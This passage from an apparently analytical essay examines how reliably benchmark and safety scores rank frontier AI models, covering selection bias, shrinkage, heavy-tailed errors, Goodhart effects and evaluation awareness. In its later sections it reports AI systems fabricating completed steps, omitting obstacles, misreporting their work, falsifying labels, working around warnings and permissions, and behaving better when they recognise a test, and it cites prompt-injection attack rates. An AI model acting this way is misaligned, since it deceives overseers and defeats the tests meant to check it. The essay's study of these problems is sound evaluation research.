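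On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two systems shared the lead in February 2026 with 79.2%. The estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. In the redrawn rankings, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time and the third-placed system 26.4%, so the order of the three was close to arbitrary. The benchmark could not settle the order within a leading group of 13 of the 173 systems. The group's size depends on how cautious the analysis is, and it had 29 members under the strictest setting Xu and colleagues tried.

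They applied the same method to 14 benchmarks, and 12 had more than one model in the leading group. As a check, they chose winners using half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it, which suggests the correction removes most but not all of the inflation.

The largest corrections, 3.07 and 3.86 points, were for two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each. One of them, a test of airline customer service, compared just seven models, and five of them were in the leading group. A company might run a trial of about this size. Its own trial would remove the luck in a public leaderboard, but if it then buys the winning model, it is selecting on a new set of lucky scores, and the luck may be greater with so few tasks. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the inflation takes roughly four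 times as many tasks.

Near-tied models can change places by chance, but also because some questions favour particular families of models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models using only the half of the questions that least favoured any one family when models of equal ability were compared, while keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. The overall ranking hardly moved, and at most 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, between 31% and 47% changed places on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when half the questions were chosen at random. On the fifth benchmark, the selected questions made no more difference than random ones, although a third of the near-tied pairs changed places either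 way.

Rankings that use an AI model to judge answers have the same problem. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ranking of ten models were too close to call, mainly because the set of prompts was limited. It notes that this share would rise the more closely matched the models were. The models on a frontier shortlist are about as closely matched as any.

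*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking reshuffling, from an analysis of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It estimated a single general ability for each model from the answers to individual questions, adjusting for influences such as who had submitted the model and how its makers had tuned it. The new ranking agreed fairly well with the published one (rank correlation 0.86). About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% remained in the top 1%.

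This is the pattern Lewis described, but it is much stronger than his argument requires. If the published and adjusted scores followed normal distributions with a correlation of about 0.86, a little under half of the top 1% should have stayed in the top 1%. The bottom of the table was steadier than that, since 64% of the lowest 1% stayed in the lowest 1%. Something other than ordinary regression to the mean seems to have affected the top. Many of the leading entries may have shared an advantage that the adjustment removed. Hardy and colleagues note that many submissions to the leaderboard were modified versions or blends of a few base models, so their errors were probably related. The errors may also have been larger at the top.

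This result has two limits for a buyer. First, the adjusted ranking is itself an estimate that depends on a statistical model, so an AI model that lost its place was not necessarily overrated. Second, both rankings concern capability, so they show only how easily the order at the top of a leaderboard can change when capability is estimated differently. The published ranks are presumably an even weaker guide to which of the leading models are most trustworthy, because these benchmarks try to measure a different quality, but Hardy and colleagues did not measure trustworthiness.

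### Shrinking scores and breaking ties

If high scores tend to overstate, the natural response is to mark them down. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*: one replaces each score with an estimate that lies somewhere between the score and the average. When M and G are on the same scale and M = G + ξ, with ξ independent of G and zero on average, the best estimate under normal distributions is

expected G = average + ρ² × (score − average)

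The multiplier here is the square of the correlation because the formula works in points. In standard deviations, as in the example of the two models, the multiplier is the correlation itself, ρ. The two multipliers differ because scores are more spread out than trustworthiness. With a correlation of 0.7, a model that scores 20 points above average should be about 10 points above average in trustworthiness.

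In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that someone who estimates several quantities at once will make smaller squared errors overall by shrinking noisy estimates than by taking each one at face value. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a guide to shrinkage methods for economists, stresses that the gains are often large in practice. It also says that shrinking improves the estimate for every member of the group if none of them is too far from the average. In the notation used here, the limit is √(2 + ε²) standard deviations of true quality, or about 1.7 when discrepancy and trustworthiness have equal variance (ε² = 1).

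This is a drawback for someone buying at the frontier, where a truly exceptional model would be past the limit and shrinkage would underrate it. But the buyer cannot tell that model from the more numerous ones that reached the same score partly through a favourable discrepancy. The shrunken estimate is still right on average across all the models with a given score.

If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinking them toward the average leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't help a firm that only wants to know which model comes first. Shrinking can change the order when some scores rest on better evidence than others. Suppose that the average model scores 60 on safety tests and that true quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Model A scored 80 on a small test with a typical error of 10 points, and Model B scored 78 on a larger test with a typical error of 5. A's lead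 over the average should be cut by half, to give an estimate of 70, and B's by only a fifth, to give 74.4. B is therefore probably the better model, even though A scored higher.

In practice, nobody can give the firm exact values for these errors or for ρ. The firm also has to choose which average to shrink towards, and the average of all models on sale may be a poor guide to the newest ones. I don't expect the formula to give a buyer a trustworthy number.

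 It is more useful as a reason to stop treating small leads as information.

When models score nearly the same, it makes sense to treat them as tied and choose between them on other evidence. On the question-answering test in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the leading model was statistically indistinguishable from 15 others. *MÖVE* suggests that buyers choose among the 16 on grounds such as transparency, sustainability or value alignment. It does not recommend this for every test. On summarisation, one model was clearly ahead, and a buyer who mainly needed summaries would have had good reason to prefer it.

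The errors in the deciding evidence must be unrelated to the errors in the original scores. Suppose the firm choosing between the two models at 2.5 and 2.3 finds a second measure of trustworthiness that is as good as the first but goes wrong for different reasons. Using both measures, it would pick the more trustworthy model about 70% of the time, up from 55%. If the second measure shares all the errors of the first, the figure stays at 55%, however many more such tests the firm uses. Another programming benchmark adds little because it mostly rewards the same skill as the last one. An outside tester's report on how the models handle explicit restrictions, or an audit of what each one did with the firm's own files, is more likely to help.

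The firm could also put off the decision. Lewis suggests that it may make sense to diversify sooner when the top candidates are this hard to separate. Splitting the same kind of work evenly between the two models would lower expected trustworthiness by only 0.07 standard deviations compared with giving it all to the higher scorer, and it would give the firm records of both models doing the same job.

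## When choosing a higher score stops helping or does harm

The advice to favour the higher scorer, if only slightly, depends on the errors in the scores being normally distributed and unrelated to trustworthiness. If either assumption fails, a higher score can stop being a good sign or even become a bad one, depending on how often very large errors occur and which models have them.

### Light and heavy tails

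In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman explains the difference with an imaginary poll of 50 students. Their total height, about 300 feet, and their total number of Instagram followers, 1,025,000, are both high. The total height is probably high because many of the students are fairly tall, perhaps because the basketball teams are in the class. The follower total is probably high because one student is a celebrity with about a million followers.

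Heights have a *light-tailed* distribution. Extreme heights are so rare that when a group's total height is unusually large, it is usually because many members are moderately tall. Follower counts are *heavy-tailed*, so when a group's total is unusually large, it is usually because one member has an enormous number of followers. Formally, a quantity X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, so that e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every s > 0.

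The normal distribution is light-tailed. If a normally distributed quantity is at least four standard deviations above average, the chance that it is at least five above is under 1%. Extremes are much more common under a *power law*, where P(X > x) falls in proportion to 1/xᵏ for some fixed k. If k is three, a value above 4 has a 51% chance of being above 5.

A model's score M is the sum of its trustworthiness G and a discrepancy ξ. If both are normally distributed and vary about equally, a model with an extremely high score probably has fairly high values of both. If only the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, the model probably has ordinary trustworthiness and an enormous discrepancy.

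With few candidates, the shape of the tail hardly affects the size of the largest error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors whose chance of exceeding x shrinks like exp(−x^θ). Normal errors correspond to θ = 2, and errors with θ below 1 are heavy-tailed. The largest of n such errors grows roughly like (ln n)^(1/θ). When θ is ½, the largest of five errors is on average about 1.05 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than the 1.16 for normal errors. But the largest of 135 is about 6.6 above, compared with 2.6 for normal errors.

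A firm therefore faces little risk from heavy tails when it chooses among five finalists. The greater risk is in the earlier selection, because if five developers had each picked the best of 27 quite different variants, they might already have favoured some with very large errors.

### What happens to the correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the correlation between M and G among only the top fraction α of scores, and ask what happens to it as α shrinks. They start with errors that are independent of G. If G and ξ are both normal, the correlation at the top is approximately

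ρ_α ≈ 1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π))

where ε² is again the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G. The correlation goes to zero, but because α appears only inside logarithms, it does so extremely slowly. With an overall correlation of 0.7, it is still about 0.18 among the top one in a million. It never turns negative.

They next suppose that trustworthiness has a limit, with G spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that ξ follows an exponential distribution, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails. Exponential errors have no "memory": however large an error a model needed to reach some threshold, its expected overshoot is the same. Once the threshold is above 1, every model needs some error to reach it, and how far a model lands past it reveals nothing about G. The correlation is then exactly zero. With an overall correlation of 0.9, this happens within the top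 14%. (The formula in the paper would put it at about the top 75%, because of a slip with the variance of G, which is 1/12 on this scale.)

When errors follow a power law, the expected overshoot past a score threshold is proportional to the error needed to reach it. A less trustworthy model needs a larger error, so if it passes the threshold, it tends to pass by more. Among models above the threshold, the less trustworthy ones therefore score higher on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between score and trustworthiness among the top-scoring models can fall to about −½ even when the overall correlation is nearly perfect.

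The effect on a buyer is easier to see in the expected value of G. In the table below, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a model picked at random has an expected G of 0.50. The overall correlation is 0.9 in every column, and only the shape of the errors differs. The power-law column uses a density that shrinks like x^−3.5, an exponent El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their plots.

| Share of models kept | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
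|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

Keeping the top tenth works well in all three cases. Stricter selection continues to help when errors are normally distributed, makes no difference when they are exponential, and does harm when they follow a power law. A buyer who knew only the overall correlation could not tell which case applied.

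El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for when to stop. It says not to keep a smaller fraction than

α ≈ √(ρ⁻² − 1)

At a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about the top 49%, and at 0.99, the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Taken literally, the rule implies that most firms should buy a middling model.

However, the rule is for heavy-tailed errors, particularly power laws, and does not hold in general. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, a buyer could keep one model in 50 billion and still find a correlation of about 0.7 among the models kept. Even for power laws the rule is rough. In the table's power-law case, expected trustworthiness keeps rising until the buyer keeps only about the top 10%, but a buyer following the rule would stop at the top 49%.

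The harm also depends on G having the lighter tail. When both quantities follow power laws and G has the heavier tail, an enormous score usually means enormous trustworthiness, and the correlation at the top approaches 1. When ξ has the heavier tail, the correlation still turns negative, but sometimes only under extreme selection. In one of their examples, where the discrepancy is very small overall, the correlation turns negative only among roughly the top one in four million.

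Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach a similar result while studying how developers train models on imperfect scores. They show that if the error ξ is independent of trustworthiness G and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected trustworthiness of everything scoring above a threshold approaches the average without selection as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and G has no upper limit, expected trustworthiness instead rises without limit.

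"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a result equivalent to picking a model at random. If the errors are independent of trustworthiness (G), choosing by score can't do worse than that on average, because a more trustworthy model is always at least as likely to pass any threshold. High scorers can be less trustworthy than average only if the errors depend on trustworthiness.

### When the correlation fades and quality still rises

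In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence and define the possible outcomes by how expected trustworthiness changes as the threshold rises, not just by the correlation.

| Outcome | Correlation among the top scores | Expected trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
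| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang defined these terms differently a year earlier. Under their definition, the power-law column above shows a strong Goodhart's law because the correlation turns negative. Under the new definition, it shows a weak one because expected trustworthiness falls only to the average of 0.50, not to zero.

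The benign case matters most to a buyer because it looks alarming even though choosing a higher score still helps. With normal distributions and an overall correlation of 0.7 between score and trustworthiness, the correlation falls to 0.37 among the top tenth of models by score and 0.29 among the top hundredth. But average trustworthiness rises from 1.23 standard deviations above the market average in the top tenth to 1.87 in the top hundredth, and reaches 3.46 among the top one in a million.

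A weaker correlation among the top-scoring models is not a warning in itself, because the correlation measures only how well scores rank those models, not how good they are on average.

A better check is to group models by score and compare their average trustworthiness. If the highest-scoring group is no more trustworthy than the one below it, choosing a higher-scoring model has stopped helping, and if it is clearly less trustworthy, that choice does harm.

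### When less trustworthy models score higher

Majka and El-Mhamdi give a simple formula for normal quantities that depend on each other. Write a for the variance of G, b for the variance of ξ, and c for their *covariance*, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of G with the score is then a + c, and the variance of the score is a + b + 2c. For each extra point of score, expected trustworthiness changes by

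(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The denominator of this fraction is a variance, so it can't be negative, and the numerator determines the sign. A higher score therefore suggests a less trustworthy model only if c is less than −a. It is not enough that untrustworthy models tend to have inflated scores.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 4, so that the discrepancy varies more than trustworthiness does. If the two are unrelated (c = 0), each extra point of score predicts 0.20 more points of trustworthiness. At c = −0.5, the discrepancy already tends to be higher for less trustworthy models, but an extra point still predicts 0.125 more. At c = −1, the score carries no information about trustworthiness. At c = −1.5, the rate is −0.5 / 2 = −0.25, so each extra point of score predicts 0.25 fewer points of trustworthiness.

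In this last case, a model that is one point less trustworthy gains 1.5 points of discrepancy on average, so it scores half a point higher. A reversal therefore happens only if less trustworthy models gain more from the test than they lose by being less trustworthy. Suppose a careless model loses five points on a safety test for its carelessness but regains three by behaving better when it seems to be under test. The test then understates the difference between it and a careful model but still ranks them correctly. The careless model would score higher than the careful one only if it regained more than five points.

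A covariance can't exceed √(ab) in size, so c can fall below −a only if b is greater than a. Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for the opposite case, where trustworthiness varies more than the discrepancy and a reversal is therefore impossible. The example with c = −1.5 is outside that case, but the formula still holds.

In that example, the correlation between score and trustworthiness is about −0.35 across the whole market. With normal distributions, trustworthiness changes with score at the same rate, on average, at every level of the score, so a measure that works for ordinary models can't reverse only at the top. A buyer who believes it has reversed there must also believe that the top differs, either in the tails of the errors or in how the models behave.

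Choosing a higher score can do harm when errors in the score are heavy-tailed and depend on trustworthiness. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the least trustworthy models have the largest errors, and expected trustworthiness falls to its minimum as the score threshold rises. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because large errors are then rarer and a model that has one is even more likely to be among the least trustworthy.

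In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of trustworthiness, so a standard check for bias would find nothing wrong. But the errors have the thickest tail for the worst candidates. Once selection is strict enough, making it stricter picks worse and worse candidates, without limit.

Errors that are neither heavy-tailed nor biased can also stop selection from helping. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the scores are exactly right for very good and very bad candidates, but noisy for everyone within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go mostly to middling candidates who were lucky, so selecting harder never finds the excellent ones. Expected quality levels off at one standard deviation above the average. Kwa and colleagues say it ends up at the average, but the better of the middling candidates need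 less luck to reach a high score.

### Where such errors could come from

Even when the measure M has a maximum, as a programming test score does, the discrepancy ξ can be very large if the goal G has no lower limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that, for algorithms in general, the upper tail of the discrepancy may simply be the lower tail of the goal. For a buyer, this would be a model that has a normal-looking score but very rarely does something ruinous, such as deleting a company's records, which makes G very low and ξ very large.

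An error like that depends on G by construction, so the theorems about independent errors do not apply to it. It also does not reverse the ranking by itself. If ruinous models are as common among middling scorers as among top scorers, a buyer gains nothing by choosing a lower-scoring model.

Feedback between a system and its users is another possible source. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content, with a test that underestimated how much the recommendations would change what the user wanted. Test results and actual performance had a correlation of 0.8 across all versions, but the version with the best test result scored 986 on actual performance, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this toy example as strong evidence about real systems. It resembles a firm's position in one way, because a short trial can't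 show how months with a persuasive assistant will change staff habits.

Dependence between the discrepancy ξ and trustworthiness G may be the more realistic worry. *Reward hacking* occurs when training on an imperfect score raises the score while making the real goal worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a large model learns to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective, which seldom looks like total failure. Its discrepancy is then large for the same reason that its trustworthiness is low. Dependence can also arise because a developer that takes great care over its model's conduct may also run harder tests and publish less flattering results. This would lower ξ where G is high without making anyone less safe. The scores would understate the careful developer's lead, and if the effect were strong enough, they would rank its model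 below less trustworthy ones.

The available measurements concern *reward models*, which score individual answers during training. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked normal, with one ambiguous result on random text, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found none high enough to cause the heavy-tailed failure. They caution that future reward models may still have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

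Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that selecting answers by reward model score will help, because such selection can lower accuracy. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, had small language models write up to 1,024 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. On tests of mathematics and multiple-choice reasoning, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the number of answers grew, even though the winning scores kept rising. A more cautious selection rule avoided the fall but also stopped improving early. Kwa and colleagues discuss a similar decline that other researchers had found earlier. They think it probably occurred because the errors depended on quality, since light-tailed errors independent of quality would not cause it.

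These results show that a reversal can happen with real scoring systems. However, they come from choosing one answer from hundreds written by the same model, so we can't infer from them how errors are distributed across the models on sale. Hsu and colleagues also use "heavy-tailed" differently, to describe prompts where many answers score close to the maximum. By that definition, their 500 prompts ranged from light-tailed to heavy-tailed.

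Measuring the tail across marketed models would be difficult because it would take many models and an independent measure of each one's trustworthiness. Hsu and colleagues warn that the standard estimator of tail heaviness is unreliable with fewer than 50 samples, and there are only a handful of frontier models at a time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list diagnosing tails as an open problem, partly because the available sample is usually biased, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of tails in real applications. For now, buyers can only guess whether errors follow a normal distribution or a power law.

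### Choosing any model above a threshold

One way to handle this uncertainty is to pick at random from the options that are good enough instead of searching for the maximum, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

The table of expected trustworthiness gives some support to this idea. A buyer who stopped at the top tenth would get 0.90 with either normal or power-law errors. Going on to the top 0.1% would gain 0.05 if the errors were normal and lose 0.27 if they followed a power law. When someone is selecting from thousands of candidates and doesn't know how the errors are distributed, stopping early gives up little and avoids a possible larger loss.

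Choosing at random is less attractive for a firm with five finalists. Suppose again that they are the top five scorers of fifty models, with normal errors and a correlation of 0.7. The top scorer's expected trustworthiness is 1.57 standard deviations above the market average, and a randomly chosen finalist's is 1.19. Choosing at random therefore lowers expected trustworthiness by 0.38 standard deviations. This is more than the firm would usually lose by picking the lower-scoring of two models with close scores, because the best of fifty tends to score well above the fifth.

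Now suppose the top scorer may be a model that is five standard deviations less trustworthy than average and reached the top by exploiting the tests. Choosing at random becomes the better policy once the chance of this exceeds about 7%. This calculation assumes that the untrustworthy model comes top. If it is equally likely to be in any of the five places, choosing at random is no safer than choosing the top scorer. Even when choosing at random does help, the firm still picks the untrustworthy model a fifth of the time if it is present, because there are only five models to choose from.

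The threshold is also hard to set. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk, and a buyer has no better answer. If the threshold is too low, the firm gives up quality without any benefit, and if it is too high, misaligned models make up more of those that pass. Once a firm has set a threshold, it can choose among the models that pass by price, or by evidence whose errors are unrelated to those in the scores, instead of choosing at random.

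A firm can also guard against heavy tails in how it combines scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average of several measures is as heavy-tailed as the most heavy-tailed of them, because one extreme result can dominate the total. Wierman recommends trimming outliers or using medians. If one model scores 69, 70, 71, 72 and 98 on five safety tests and another scores 74 on all of them, the first has the higher average (76 against 74) but the lower median (71 against 74). The median protects the firm from a large error on one test, though it also ignores a real strength that only one test can detect. It does not help if the same error inflates all five results.

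## What changes when a model leaves the range where its tests were checked

Medians, thresholds and shrinkage all rely on a score meaning the same thing for the newest models as it did for older ones. A score's *validated range* is the set of models, tasks and conditions in which someone has compared the score with how models behaved. The most capable models are usually at the edge of this range or beyond it. If the relationship between measured quality M and trustworthiness G is different there, even careful analysis of the older data won't give the right answer. This problem is called extremal Goodhart. Height, for example, generally helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record would make a poor player.

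### An approximation that fails and a rule that changes

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In *model insufficiency*, one relationship holds everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that leaves out a term. That term is small in the cases they examined but large in the cases selection later reaches.

Suppose that a model's trustworthiness G depends on its test score s through G = s − s²/160, and that researchers have checked only models scoring between 0 and 40. The straight line G = 0.75s + 1.7 fits those models almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.99 and no error larger than 1.7 points. For a model that scores 100, the line predicts a trustworthiness of 77, but the true value is 37.5, slightly less than the 40 of a model that scores 80. The squared term causes this error, and the formula does not change at 40 or 80.

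Better data can solve this problem in principle. If each measurement of trustworthiness had a typical error of 5 points, researchers would need about 350 models from the 0–40 range for an 80% chance of detecting the bend, whereas a single model that scored 100 would reveal it.

In a *change in regime*, the relationship between the measure M and the goal G differs on the two sides of a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple version is G = M + x up to a score of a, and G = M + y above it. They give two examples from wind. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so measured wind speed stops matching the damage. The relationship between wind speed and height also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, even if every instrument works. In both cases, someone who has only measured below the boundary can't learn what happens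 above it, however many measurements they take.

A change of this kind does not have to reverse the ranking. Suppose the boundary is a score of 80, and every model above it is 30 points less trustworthy than its score suggests. A buyer comparing only models that score above 80 would still rank them correctly, but would trust the winner with too much. A buyer comparing models that score 78, 85 and 95 would choose the 95, whose trustworthiness is 65, over the 78, whose trustworthiness matches its score.

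### A reversal that the overall correlation hides

Two measures can correlate highly across the whole market even if they rank the top models in exactly the opposite order. This constructed example lists ten models in order of score, and 10 is the best rank on both measures.

| Rank by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by trustworthiness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

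The usual rank correlation for n models is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The ranks differ only for the top four models, and the squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The correlation is therefore 1 − 120/990, or about 0.88, across all ten models, but −1 among the top four.

The scores work very well for drawing up a shortlist here, since the four highest scorers are also the four most trustworthy models. Within the shortlist, choosing the top scorer is worse than choosing at random. The top scorer has a trustworthiness rank of 7, where higher means more trustworthy, while a random choice from the four would average 8.5.

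Restricting the range would, by itself, weaken the correlation but not reverse it. If both measures were normally distributed and their overall correlation were 0.88, the correlation among the top 40% of models would still be about 0.72.

Comparing groups of models can also miss the reversal if the groups are too broad. The top four average 8.5 in trustworthiness and the other six average 3.5, so the top group appears more trustworthy. The reversal shows only when the top four are split, with the top two averaging 7.5 and the next two averaging 9.5.

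Someone who found this pattern in real data should still be cautious, because four models whose scores were unrelated to their trustworthiness would rank in exactly reverse order one time in 24. An analyst examining 20 independent shortlists of four such models would have a 57% chance of finding at least one reversal by luck. A believable claim of reversal therefore also needs a cause that would make the relationship different among the strongest models.

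### Raters who miss the flaws

User ratings depend on raters noticing flaws. Suppose an older model's work has serious flaws in 10% of tasks and raters catch 90% of them, so they see problems in 9% of tasks. A newer model's work has serious flaws in 12% of tasks, but it is longer and more expert, so raters catch only half of the flaws. They see problems in 6% of tasks and give the worse model the better rating. This happens whenever the share of flaws that raters catch falls by a larger factor than the flaw rate rises.

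Frontier models' flaws seem to be getting harder to see. In early tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model sometimes fabricated completed steps or, on difficult problems, submitted proofs it knew were wrong. Its competence made these cases harder to spot in transcripts, though Anthropic could still detect them. According to the system card for OpenAI's November models, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. A customer who reads only the final report can't notice these omissions.

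Even a careful grading scheme can put models in the wrong order. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, gives points for each criterion an answer meets, so longer answers have more chances to score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and Astra 56.9, but that Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5 after an adjustment for length. A correction like this is possible only when someone has noticed the flaw, as OpenAI had here.

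This evidence is indirect, because it does not measure how much worse raters become as models improve. Some of it also suggests that ratings could remain reliable. In a test of whether models misdescribe their own coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as its successor, Astra. If flaws become rarer that quickly, raters can miss a larger share of them and still correctly judge which model is better.

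### Tests that hit their ceiling

A test no longer distinguishes between models once nearly all of them pass it. In May 2025, most of OpenAI's models scored about 0.99 out of 1 for refusing harmful requests, according to eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'*. OpenAI calls this "saturation". It dropped two older tests of *prompt injection* from the Astra card for the same reason. In prompt injection, an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads.

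Scores on the Consensus version of HealthBench were accurate enough, but they were too close to the ceiling to usefully rank the five OpenAI models in the card. All five scored between 95.1 and 95.6, and the oldest, GPT-5.5, came first by a tenth of a point. On HealthBench Professional, a harder version for clinicians' work, scores ranged from 51.8 to 64.7 and GPT-5.5 came last.

A near-perfect test result can also overstate how well a model resists attack. On OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol. Part of the gap between Astra's two results comes from the number of attempts, since at least one of 15 independent attempts with a 0.21% chance each would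 succeed about 3% of the time. The rest presumably reflects different attacks. Astra was clearly better than Sol on both tests, but a buyer who saw only the first might conclude that hidden instructions were no longer a problem.

Even a test with zero failures may not show how a model will behave when the prompt changes slightly. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had Astra label data in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra produced no false labels. By the usual statistical rule, this puts the true rate for that kind of prompt below about 1 in 6,700 with 95% confidence. But in 10,000 runs with a very similar prompt that left out the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, or about 1 in 590, so the bound did not hold there.

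A ceiling effect, where models score near a test's maximum, weakens the relationship between score and trustworthiness but doesn't by itself reverse it. It is also the easiest of these problems to notice, because anyone who reads the model card can see a table full of 99s.

### Models that recognise the test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to see and could do more damage. The best evidence that it changes behaviour comes from a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, became more common when the researchers removed the thought that this was a test and less common when they added it. Training against covert actions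 had cut them from 13.0% to 0.4% of cases in one model, o3. But the training also made the models mention tests more explicitly, so some of that improvement may have been limited to tests.

Awareness has mostly risen from one generation to the next, though the figures are not steady.

| Setting | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests for GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 checkpoint, 43% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 16% |
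| Apollo's tests for GPT-6, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5, 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra, 41.1% |
| Coding tasks replayed from OpenAI staff's work | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 9.6% |

The first row comes from Forkast and the other two from the Astra card. GPT-5.5 has two very different figures, which suggests that the tests and the version of the model matter about as much as the generation. The Astra card says that Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning for its comparison, so the 16% may rest on a different kind of evidence. The trend resumed after Astra. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, newer and higher-tier models were more aware on every test shown in a chart that OpenAI published in December 2026.

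OpenAI's percentages measure what a model writes in its reasoning, so a lower figure could mean that the model suspects a test less often or that it mentions the suspicion less often. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity instead. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found evidence that the model had considered that it might be in a test without writing so. Anthropic had not used this method on earlier models, so there are no earlier figures to compare with this one.

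A simple calculation shows roughly how much test awareness could distort a score. If a model recognises a share w of its tests and never misbehaves in those, its measured failure rate is (1 − w) times its real one. A rise in w from 27.7% to 41.1% would then make failures look 19% rarer, even if the model behaved the same elsewhere.

That is a sizeable error, but smaller than many of the improvements that developers report. In one of OpenAI's tests, models doing an office task ran into a warning or a denied permission. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Apollo's figure for how often Astra recognised a test at that effort was 50.6%. If Astra had recognised that share of OpenAI's tests and always behaved well in them, and Sol had recognised none, Astra's real rate would be about 38%, still better than Sol's 64%. Astra would have had to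 recognise about 70% of the tests to explain the whole difference.

Test awareness could still reverse the ranking of two models with similar failure rates. Suppose one model has a true failure rate of 2% and recognises 20% of its tests, while another has a true rate of 3% and recognises 60%. If neither fails a test it recognises, their measured failure rates would be 1.6% and 1.2%, and the less trustworthy model would look safer. Finalists on a shortlist of frontier models are more likely to be like this pair than like Sol and Astra.

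The direction of the error is uncertain too. A model that believes it is in a toy environment may be careless because nothing seems to be at stake, so the test overstates how often it fails in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models which reasoned a lot about being graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. It also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. A test's validity therefore depends on which model is taking it, and the fact that it worked on last year's models is limited evidence that it works now.

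GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes the similar scores as a sign that the newer model is less trustworthy. This follows if awareness makes models look better than they are, but OpenAI's production finding suggests that it sometimes makes them look worse. In that case, similar scores are not enough to determine whether the newer model is more or less trustworthy.

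### New abilities and untested failures

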